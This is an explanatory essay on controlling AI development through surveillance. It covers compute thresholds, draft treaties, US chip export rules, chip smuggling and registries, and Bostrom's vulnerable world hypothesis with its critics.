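# Surveillance as a Means of Controlling AI Development

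## What does it mean to control AI development by surveillance?

Controlling AI development by surveillance means systematically monitoring the hardware, facilities and people involved in building advanced AI, so that a government or an international body can detect and stop forbidden projects. No government does all of this, but some do parts of it. The European Union attaches legal duties to models above a certain size, and the United States requires companies that export AI chips to find out who will use them. Researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI want to go much further, and some have drafted treaties that would ban training large models worldwide and send inspectors into data centres to enforce the ban.

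Suppose such a ban is in force and a state wants to know whether anyone is breaking it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a concrete limit. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race towards AI that outperforms humans at everything. Its draft treaty would forbid training a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Developers using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and have to accept monitoring. Those using fewer than 10²² would have neither duty.

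The state can monitor AI development at several points. Training at that scale takes specialised chips, whose manufacture and sale leave records. The chips also need electricity and cooling. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts around the clock, and the cooling plant for a building like that is visible from a satellite. Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, whose customer accounts are another source of information. Inside the data centre, instruments or inspectors could examine the workloads (the jobs the chips are running).

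Published work is also a source of information. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese companies show traces of a generation of chips that those companies can only rent or smuggle. Other sources are engineers who change jobs and employees who might talk to an inspector or blow the whistle.

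Proposals differ in how much of this surveillance they would use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight published schemes for international AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance, four include interviews or human intelligence, and only two would monitor where AI researchers work. Most of the schemes evidently favor monitoring machines over monitoring people, partly because of how AI systems are made.

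### Compute, training and the legal limit

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During *training*, a computer sets the weights by running enormous amounts of data through the network and gradually adjusting them to improve the outputs. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, may take tens of thousands of chips, while a single copy can run on perhaps a few dozen.

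*Compute* is the computing power that both activities use. An *AI chip* is a processor specialised for this work. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock of them into H100-equivalents. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A *compute threshold* is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies.

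An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, one chip would need nearly 80 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 16 chips would need about five years, and 10,000 chips would need about three days. Scher and colleagues would allow no group larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this limit is far below what a large company would notice in its budget.

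There is no agreement on where to set the limit. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, which brings extra duties but no ban. Four of the eight schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set an outright prohibition, with limits that vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they concede, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, would have exceeded it by a factor of about four.

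A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as researchers find ways to get the same ability out of less compute. A model trained at 10²⁴ FLOP some years from now will be more capable than one trained at 10²⁴ FLOP today. Developers can also often get better results from an existing model by letting it compute for longer on each question, but this inference compute adds nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* found that every threshold regime it examined attaches duties to training compute and none attaches any to inference.

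### Why overseers look at compute

The standard argument for controlling AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), which credits work from 2018 with first pointing out that compute mattered for this purpose. The paper describes three technical ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and compute), which skilled people are needed to combine. Compute has grown the fastest, and its growth is the easiest to measure. The amount used in notable training runs doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023, mostly because companies bought more chips. Anyone who wants to build a frontier model must therefore obtain a lot of hardware.

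That hardware, they argue, has four properties that suit an overseer.

A large AI cluster is detectable because it draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, fills a building the size of several football fields, and needs permits and a grid connection before it opens.

Computing hardware is *excludable*, which means that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Ideas are different, because once a paper or a dataset is on the internet, copies cost nothing and nobody can recall them. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

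Compute is also *quantifiable*, because chips have known speeds and an inspector can count them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

The last property is a *concentrated supply chain*. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. Two years after Sastry and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten describe much the same bottlenecks and do not expect the supply chain to become less concentrated in the coming years. A government with influence over a few firms can in principle track every new AI chip from the factory onwards.

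Sastry and colleagues rated the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

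These ratings are the authors' judgements, not measurements, though the ordering is hard to dispute. The row for quantifiability needs the most care. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be easily measured, reported and verified. That is true of a chip the overseer can inspect directly, but less clearly true of a training run in somebody else's data centre, where the overseer has to know what the chips did over several months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) looked at compute thresholds in existing regulation, including the EU AI Act and a 2023 American executive order (since revoked by President Trump), and found that they all relied on developers' self-reported figures. None had an independent technical means of checking those figures or detecting unreported training runs.

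Detectability has a similar limit, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A satellite can find a data centre, but most large data centres do ordinary computing, and the building's exterior does not reveal which model is inside. To learn that, the overseer needs the owner's cooperation or some other means of access.

### Watching things and watching people

*Surveillance* here means systematically monitoring people, objects or activities to detect or prevent something. *Targeted surveillance* monitors suspects or sites chosen beforehand, while *mass surveillance* covers a whole population without prior suspicion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a civilisation might need mass surveillance to survive certain inventions.

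A second distinction, independent of the first, is whether an overseer watches people or things, such as chips, power lines and buildings. A register of every AI chip in the world would be as comprehensive as any mass surveillance, but most people would never appear in it because they do not own a data-centre processor. A programme that tracked the careers and contacts of two hundred researchers would be narrowly targeted but would reach much further into their lives. Sastry and colleagues say that civil liberties such as privacy and freedom of association and thought "rightly" limit the governance of talent. These limits are a large part of the appeal of governing hardware, which its advocates hope will make watching people unnecessary.

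Cloud computing blurs the line between monitoring machines and monitoring people or firms. A *know-your-customer rule* requires a provider to establish who is renting its chips and to report certain customers, which turns a record about machines into a record about people and firms. Monitoring workloads goes further, because a job running on a rented chip may contain a hospital's patient data or a company's unreleased product.

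Governments can limit the intrusion through *selective policing*, which applies rules and scrutiny to only some actors. They can select actors by size, as a compute threshold does. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of any such system entirely. Governments can also select actors by identity.

The American export rule of November 2026 does both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes a gap in earlier controls, which restricted shipping advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in third countries. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that they know provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These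 are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Exporters must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

ChinaTalk puts the trigger at roughly 760 H100s. By the arithmetic used above, a cluster of that size would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks, so the rule covers fairly modest projects, but only for certain customers. An American company can rent the same machines in the same building without triggering the rule. ChinaTalk notes that a Chinese firm renting in Virginia is not covered either, at least for now, and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems like those used by online shops. These limits make sense for a government that wants to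 slow a rival, but a state that wanted to detect any training above a legal limit would learn very little from the rule about most of the companies at the frontier.

### Whom the overseer is looking for

How well any of this works depends on who is hiding, and from whom.

Treaty drafters worry most about a **secret state project**. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead their proposed coalition, and they expect each to demand assurance that the other is not running a covert programme. A government can hide a project in ways that no company can. It can close its airspace, withhold electricity records, put a data centre under a mountain and forbid its staff to speak. Foreign intelligence agencies do most of the monitoring in this case, and domestic law does not help them.

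A **known company** presents nearly the opposite problem. The overseer knows its name and roughly what it is working on, but not where its computing takes place or what it is for. The policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, citing the White House, recounted in the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. For companies willing to cooperate, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes regular reports, checked by outside auditors, on how a company divides its compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Lifland thinks nearly every scheme for slowing AI depends on something like this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips nobody is monitoring.

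An overseer may also face a **small or ideologically driven group**, such as a criminal gang, a sect, or a few engineers convinced that the world needs their machine. Such a group is not going to train a frontier model from scratch with sixteen chips, even over five years. But it could modify a model that somebody else has published or stolen, or build a specialised one, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous specialised systems may need little compute. Fines and lost licences, which would deter a company, may not deter these groups. Their hardware would also give off few signals, since 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container. An overseer who feared such groups most would soon consider using informants and intercepting messages, which means watching people. Falling compute requirements would give the overseer more reason to do this, because they increase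 the number of groups that could do real damage.

Two questions remain. The first is whether such control can work, which requires an overseer to find the chips, tell what they are being used for and keep up as dangerous models come to need less hardware. The second is how much it would harm a free society. Its proponents acknowledge risks. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets and the concentration of power among the risks of governing compute. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they believe that the present course carries more.

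## Why do some argue that advanced technology calls for mass surveillance?

An overseer who fears a few determined people more than companies or states has a reason to watch everyone, because nobody knows in advance who those people are. Nick Bostrom developed this argument in detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Global Policy, 2019). His article is mostly about weapons and hardly mentions AI, so it matters how much of his reasoning also applies to AI.

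### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet invented such a technology, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and could not uninvent it if it did.

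His main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have had to explain the danger. If a government had shut the physics departments, some of the expelled students would have worked out why. Nobody could have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries. Sooner or later, hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

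The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

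- States have a limited capacity for *preventive policing*. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for *global governance*. States have no dependable way to solve shared problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have *diverse motivations*. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

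The danger from the apocalyptic residual depends on what its members can obtain. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year. Most cities would probably survive if such a team could produce only one bulky nuclear device, but a single successful team anywhere could kill billions if it produced a pathogen deadly enough to do so from one release.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and they call for different remedies:

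| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | A few people with extreme motives and cheap means | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whoever launches nuclear weapons first survives | Powerful states with an incentive to attack | Global governance |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": the climate reacts several times more strongly to emissions | Very many ordinary people, each doing slight damage | Global governance and ordinary regulation |
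| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment destroys the planet | Nobody intends it, and careful people overlook the risk | More caution by whoever goes first, which helps only a little |

Surveillance of individuals is central only to the easy-nukes case. It matters less for climate change, because a state can punish polluters afterwards and the climate can tolerate a few who get away with it. Bostrom is unsure that domestic surveillance would help at all where a state could safely strike first. It might make arms treaties easier to verify, but governments with firmer control over their populations have also fought the bloodiest wars. An older version of the worry also focused on governments. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes a 1945 speech in which Bertrand Russell pictured London's monuments as heaps of rubble, and his remedy was to abolish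 war.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom arrives at mass surveillance by ruling out other ways to prevent a technological catastrophe. Halting technology would mean stopping inventive work nearly everywhere, and he considers permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe too. Secrecy fails because information leaks and other people make the same discoveries. Restricting materials works when a weapon requires something rare, such as uranium, but not when it can be made from common materials such as glass. Deterrence fails against people who accept their own destruction. The remaining option is to monitor people closely enough to catch attackers while they are preparing.

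Bostrom illustrates what this could involve with a "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard can see into every cell. Everyone wears a *freedom tag* around the neck, a device with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. It sends encrypted video and audio to the cloud, where AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse. Encrypting messages would not hide them,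 because the cameras would record whatever people typed. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name "freedom tag" to remind readers how such a system could be misused.

Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring everybody on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of world output, or about $1.1 trillion a year for nearly eight billion people. The $140 figure only illustrates what would be affordable. Bostrom does not break down the cost of the tags, networks and officers, though he thinks that at this price the savings from reducing ordinary crime would plausibly exceed the cost of the system.

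Bostrom considers building the surveillance system before a black ball appears and leaving most of it unused, because construction would take many years and the warning could be very short. For example, a laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anybody could use it to kill millions. Bostrom admits that building the system in advance would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on.

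### What Bostrom recommends and what he only analyses

Bostrom does not propose the panopticon as a policy for today, although critics often write as though he did. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against more surveillance and stronger global governance. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for both, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, and that the weight of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

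His actual recommendations are more modest. He says researchers should not work on bioweapons or on laser methods of enriching uranium, and funders should favour protective technologies over dangerous ones. For biology, he suggests background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of materials and tighter know-your-customer rules for suppliers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a synthesis machine.

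Bostrom still wants governments to take the panopticon seriously. He believes that a *general* ability to survive easy-nukes inventions would need real-time surveillance of the whole world, and he calls the smaller measures partial and perhaps temporary. He also writes that some increase in the risk of totalitarian rule might be worth accepting.

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) attacked "Bostrom's plan" as a cure-all that would make matters worse. When a reader objected in the comments, Tabarrok conceded that his wording had been sloppy and that Bostrom claims only a pro tanto reason, one that other considerations can outweigh. He took the panopticon to be mostly a rhetorical device, but still thought the narrower claim was wrong. The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends Bostrom on this point against other critics in *Metatechnological mapping and the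 Ye Wenjie effect*, a later reply for Global Policy. He reads the measures in Bostrom's article as becoming more drastic only in proportion to the threat.

### How much a small leak matters

Take an invented example of an easy-nukes world. A million people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

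1 − (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of people and p is the yearly chance for each. With these numbers it comes to about 63 percent, even though almost everyone in the group is harmless.

Suppose that a surveillance system stops 99 percent of the attempts. The yearly risk falls to about 1 percent, but the cumulative risk over fifty years is still roughly 39 percent (1 − 0.99^50).

| Share of attempts stopped | Risk in one year | Risk over fifty years |
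| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

To keep the fifty-year risk to 1 percent, the system could miss only about one attempt in 5,000. Police do not come close to this with any ordinary crime, and a system tuned to miss so few attempts would also raise more false alarms.

Gaps in coverage have the same effect as failures of detection. If the system worked perfectly but 1 percent of the million lived in a country that refused to install it, the yearly risk would again be about 1 percent. This is why Bostrom thinks preventive policing would need global governance. If one person could use a pathogen to kill billions, he says, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to opt out. He compares a state that did so to protect privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

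The example is also too optimistic in treating each attempt as independent. Someone who finds a way to fool the cameras can tell others, and the system will then stop a smaller share of their attempts.

A surveillance system that misses some attempts could still be worth having. In the example, it lengthens the average wait for the first catastrophe from about a year to about a century, and people might use that time to find a better defence. But surveillance would then be a way to gain time, which is all Bostrom claims for several of the alternatives he sets aside.

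Nobody would know N or p in practice. Bostrom suggests treating each power of ten as about equally likely, so that a new weapon might let an average person kill a million people, or ten million, and so on up to everyone alive. That range spans about four powers of ten. Halving the number of would-be attackers shifts the odds by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so he expects it to remove 5 or 10 percent of the risk. By the same reasoning, surveillance that stopped 99 percent of attempts, a shift of two powers of ten, would remove only about half of the risk.

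### Do the premises hold?

**Few people want mass destruction.** In another Effective Altruism Forum essay, *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Catherine Brewer (2022) points out that the apocalyptic residual groups together very different people. Terrorists who use destruction for political ends may be open to negotiation. People who want destruction for its own sake are not, but there are far fewer of them, and she expects them to be less competent and less well connected. She also observes that terrible acts already seem feasible but keep not happening. Either they are harder than they look, or the people who want to commit them are not very capable, or existing precautions work better than pessimists suppose.

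The best reply is that an easy-nukes technology would by definition remove the need for competence. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. Their failure to obtain them reflects how hard such weapons were to get at the time. Brewer's point is therefore a reason to lower estimates of the danger today, but it does not weaken the claim about what would happen if a black ball were discovered.

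The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says that he has yet to see a data series in which small groups become more destructive over time, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also repeats the lawyers' warning that extreme cases make bad law. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that a black ball could appear without any earlier trend. That is true, but it also means that even many years without a disaster would be little evidence against the hypothesis, and an argument for watching everybody should have some evidence behind it.

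Humanity's record with past inventions cannot settle whether the hypothesis is true. Tabarrok, who is skeptical of it, illustrated this with an estimate. He reckoned that humanity has produced at least 220 million inventions and ideas, and perhaps a billion. For the odds to favor all of them being safe, each batch of 100,000 must have had at least a 99.97 percent chance of being safe, or 99.993 percent on the larger count. But if invention keeps accelerating to three billion a year by about 2200, even the 99.993 percent figure leaves only a 12 percent chance of getting through a single year safely. He assumes that the risk per invention stays constant, which he admits is doubtful.

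Tabarrok's own main argument is that defences may improve. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could limit the harm from a biological attack without anyone wearing a tag, and people could protect themselves against easy nukes by constructing stronger buildings and living further apart. He imagines an urn with two balls, a black one and its antidote. Someone who draws one at a time has an even chance of drawing the black ball first, but someone who draws both together is safe. He concludes that having more researchers working at once makes an antidote more likely to arrive in time, and that faster progress shortens any dangerous gap.

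The model works only if there is a defence against every black ball. Tabarrok assumes there is, because he thinks a civilisation with all possible technologies would be safe. Bostrom doubts it, since there may never be an adequate defence against nuclear weapons, and attackers may keep the advantage even when technology has matured. A defence also has to be manufactured and distributed before it protects anyone, so discovering it on the same day as the weapon would help little. Still, better defences would make every failure of surveillance less deadly, and Bostrom also wants protective technologies to be developed first. He and Tabarrok disagree mainly over whether governments can tell which technologies are protective.

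**Other remedies exist.** Brewer lists bans on some research, limits on publication and psychological screening for people with dangerous knowledge. Tabarrok doubts bans because, if governments forbade laser enrichment of uranium, companies that wanted it for power stations would obey, while North Korea and Iran would carry on. A supporter of stronger global governance could fully accept this argument, since it is an objection to unenforceable rules.

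Ćirković presents two remedies as additions to Bostrom's. The first is to map the space of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that governments can identify the black balls and avoid them. He compares this map to a good mechanic's mental picture of a car, which helps the mechanic find a fault. But nobody has seen a civilisation destroy itself with its own invention, whereas mechanics have seen many cars break down. A detailed map would also be useful to the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information.

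The second is to shrink the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates many of the people in it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who comes to despise humanity after seeing Red Guards beat her father to death, and invites aliens to invade. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, and Bostrom's estimate of the effect of halving the residual suggests that deradicalisation would achieve little. More interestingly, Ćirković argues that surveillance might make the residual larger. In the example above, if a system stopped 99 percent of attempts but its intrusions doubled the number of people making them, the fifty-year risk would rise from 39 percent to 63 percent.

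**Relying on surveillance alone creates a single point of failure.** Brewer prefers several overlapping defences, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. She worries that a panopticon that seemed to work would lead people to neglect other defences. Two independent defences that each stop 90 percent of attempts together stop 99 percent, but two that rely on the same cameras may stop barely more than either would alone. Bostrom's argument is compatible with using other defences, but his claim that only surveillance gives general protection encourages people to rely on it.

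Whoever ran the system could also fail, or use it for other ends. Tabarrok argues that a world state powerful enough to police all technology would put its own survival first, suppress dissent and seek out the most dangerous weapons for itself. He also doubts that it would do its job, since existing governments could tax pollution but many subsidise fossil fuels instead. The comparison is not quite fair, because governments gain votes by giving money to farmers or drivers but would gain nothing by letting someone destroy a city. To guard against abuse of power, Bostrom proposes designing the system so that it runs only with the permission of several independent parties and gives each official only the information they need. This is the weakest part of his case, and he says himself that how likely it is to work in practice needs further study.

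### Does the argument carry over to AI?

Bostrom names AI as one of several fields that might give states a strong incentive to do something destructive. In a note, he describes a race to build machine superintelligence in which the leading developer must choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a less careful rival. Both cases belong with the safe first strike rather than easy nukes, because the dangerous actors are few and powerful and respond to ordinary incentives. Bostrom's remedy for this kind of problem is global governance.

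Suppose ten organisations are racing, and each has a 5 percent chance a year of causing a disaster. The combined risk is about 40 percent a year, not far below that of the million people in the earlier example. But an overseer could watch ten organisations without monitoring anyone else. It would still have to find them all, and a secret eleventh project would be as serious a gap in surveillance as a country without freedom tags.

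As long as training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, AI development resembles the real history of nuclear weapons more than Bostrom's imaginary one. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which he credits partly to treaties and partly to the difficulty of making the material. AI chips play a similar role to enriched uranium, though they are harder for inspectors to monitor because millions are in legitimate use. Renting chips from a cloud provider that knows its customers closely parallels his proposal that a few monitored companies make DNA for everyone else. On the evidence so far, the vulnerable world hypothesis supports monitoring large AI projects but gives little reason to monitor the general public.

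Using the panopticon against dangerous AI is also somewhat circular, because only AI could watch billions of video feeds. Tabarrok says that a system that observes every person on Earth and can summon armed police is itself a massive AI risk. This objection is fair against any version that lets machines make the decisions, though software that only classifies images need not have goals of its own.

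The comparison with uranium no longer holds once a model is finished. A stolen bomb design is little use without fissile material, but a thief who copies a model's weights gets most of what its makers spent a fortune to produce, and can run it on a small fraction of the chips that trained it. If such a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a leak might increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe from a handful to many thousands within days. The amateur would still need a laboratory and materials, which is another reason to put checks on those as well as on chips.

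## Can governments find AI chips and keep track of them?

AI chips are easiest to record before anyone buys them. The supply chain is so concentrated that a handful of companies know how many chips exist. The designer, usually Nvidia, sells the chips to manufacturers such as the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, which build them into servers. The servers then go to a cloud company or another data-centre owner, often through a distributor. Every transfer leaves a record, but different parties hold these records, and each record covers only part of the supply chain.

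| Stage | Who would hold the record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | Factory and designer | How many chips exist, and the identity of each | Who will end up with them |
| Sale | Designer, server maker, distributor | The first buyers | Later resale |
| Export licence | Exporting government | The approved buyer and quantity | Whether the chips shipped, and whether they stayed |
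| Registry | A regulator | The declared owner and site of each chip | Whether the declaration is true |
| Inspection | Chipmaker or government | Which chips are on the site that day | Where they are a month later |

American controls rely heavily on the export licence. According to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published in June 2026, companies need one to send advanced AI chips to China, and several of their duties depend on what they know about the final user. But a licence only gives permission to export, so it is weak evidence of where chips are. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that a congressional committee chair released that month. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

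Sales records become less reliable with each resale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

A *chip registry* would cover those later transfers. It would record each chip's owner and site, and anyone who sold or moved a chip would have to update its entry, much as car owners do. Inspectors could then check a sample of the entries. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 100 of them, an inspector who looks for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only ten chips were missing, the inspector would need to look for about 2,600 for the same chance. Sampling therefore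 works well for detecting the loss of a whole cluster but poorly for a single server, and it doesn't help find undeclared sites.

A registry could start with newly made chips, which is practical because few factories make them. Scher and colleagues include this in their draft treaty so that new chips cannot escape monitoring. If the world's stock doubled every year, the unrecorded older chips would make up only an eighth of it after three years, but their number would fall only as they wore out. That number matters more than the share for enforcing a fixed limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, because a secret project needs only enough chips for one training run.

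### How many chips go astray

Chip smuggling usually begins with a legal sale, according to Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, sends them on to China and then disappears. Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

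*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, describes a recent case that fits this pattern. Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and Gigabyte then confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia. Gigabyte could trace the servers from its records once Bloomberg had found them, but a record of the first delivery cannot, on its own, show that servers have since been moved.

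The published figures for the size of the trade measure different things:

- The Financial Times, whose investigation Transformer cites, found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion secretly reached China in just three months.
- The American Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle "billions of dollars' worth" of AI chips, in the words of Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a congressional committee's press release. This is the alleged size of one conspiracy.
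- Nvidia gave no number. In October 2026, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), it called the diversion that authorities and the press had found insignificant, a drop in the ocean next to the computing capacity China already had.

None of the three is an estimate of all smuggling, since each starts from what somebody detected. They also contradict each other less than they seem to. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figure for 16 H100s, $1 billion buys some 32,000 chips. Smugglers probably charge more, so the true number may be lower. That is under 0.2 percent of the world's stock by Epoch AI's estimate, which supports Nvidia's description. But 32,000 H100s working together could pass 10²⁴ FLOP within a day, so losses that hardly affect the commercial balance between two countries could still defeat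 a treaty that bans large training runs everywhere.

Chip smuggling is no longer in dispute. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but at the December hearing he said that he did, regretfully, believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, as the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted its technology.

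### Finding chips that have already been sold

Any treaty signed now would begin with millions of chips already in use. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police forces to find them by combining supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, open-source research, monitoring of power use, whistleblowers and *challenge inspections* (short-notice visits to a site the other side has picked).

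An overseer would start by subtracting the chips that owners have declared from the chips that chipmakers have sold, then look for the rest. Epoch AI's figures leave 4.5 million chips without a known owner, enough for 450 clusters of 10,000. Most of these presumably belong to law-abiding firms that never had a reason to publish their holdings, and requiring owners to report would quickly account for many of them. The remaining chips would be harder to find because their owners would have strong reasons not to report them.

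How easily an overseer could find a hidden cluster depends mostly on its size. The table uses the speed and price assumed earlier, and assumes about one kilowatt of power per chip, including cooling.

| H100s in the cluster | Power | Price of the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 16 kW | $0.5 million | 5 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | $3 million | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $31 million | 1 month |
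| 10,000 | 10 MW | $310 million | 3 days |

The largest clusters would be hard to hide from a determined intelligence service, because their power supplies and cooling plants could give them away and a $310 million purchase involves banks, insurers and auditors. A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the treaty's limit in a month, but it needs only about as much electricity as 800 American homes. Many ordinary factories use more, so an overseer could not pick it out from power company records or satellite photographs. To find it, the overseer would depend on sales records, payments and people who talk, such as the technicians who installed the racks.

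Financial records are useful only if somebody can tell who is behind a company, and the Megaspeed case suggests that this can take a long time. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that has been a major Nvidia customer, is under criminal investigation in America over chip smuggling. It says it complies with export law, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips. He also said that Nvidia was still learning "in real time" about Megaspeed's affiliated businesses and financial entities, more than a year after Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

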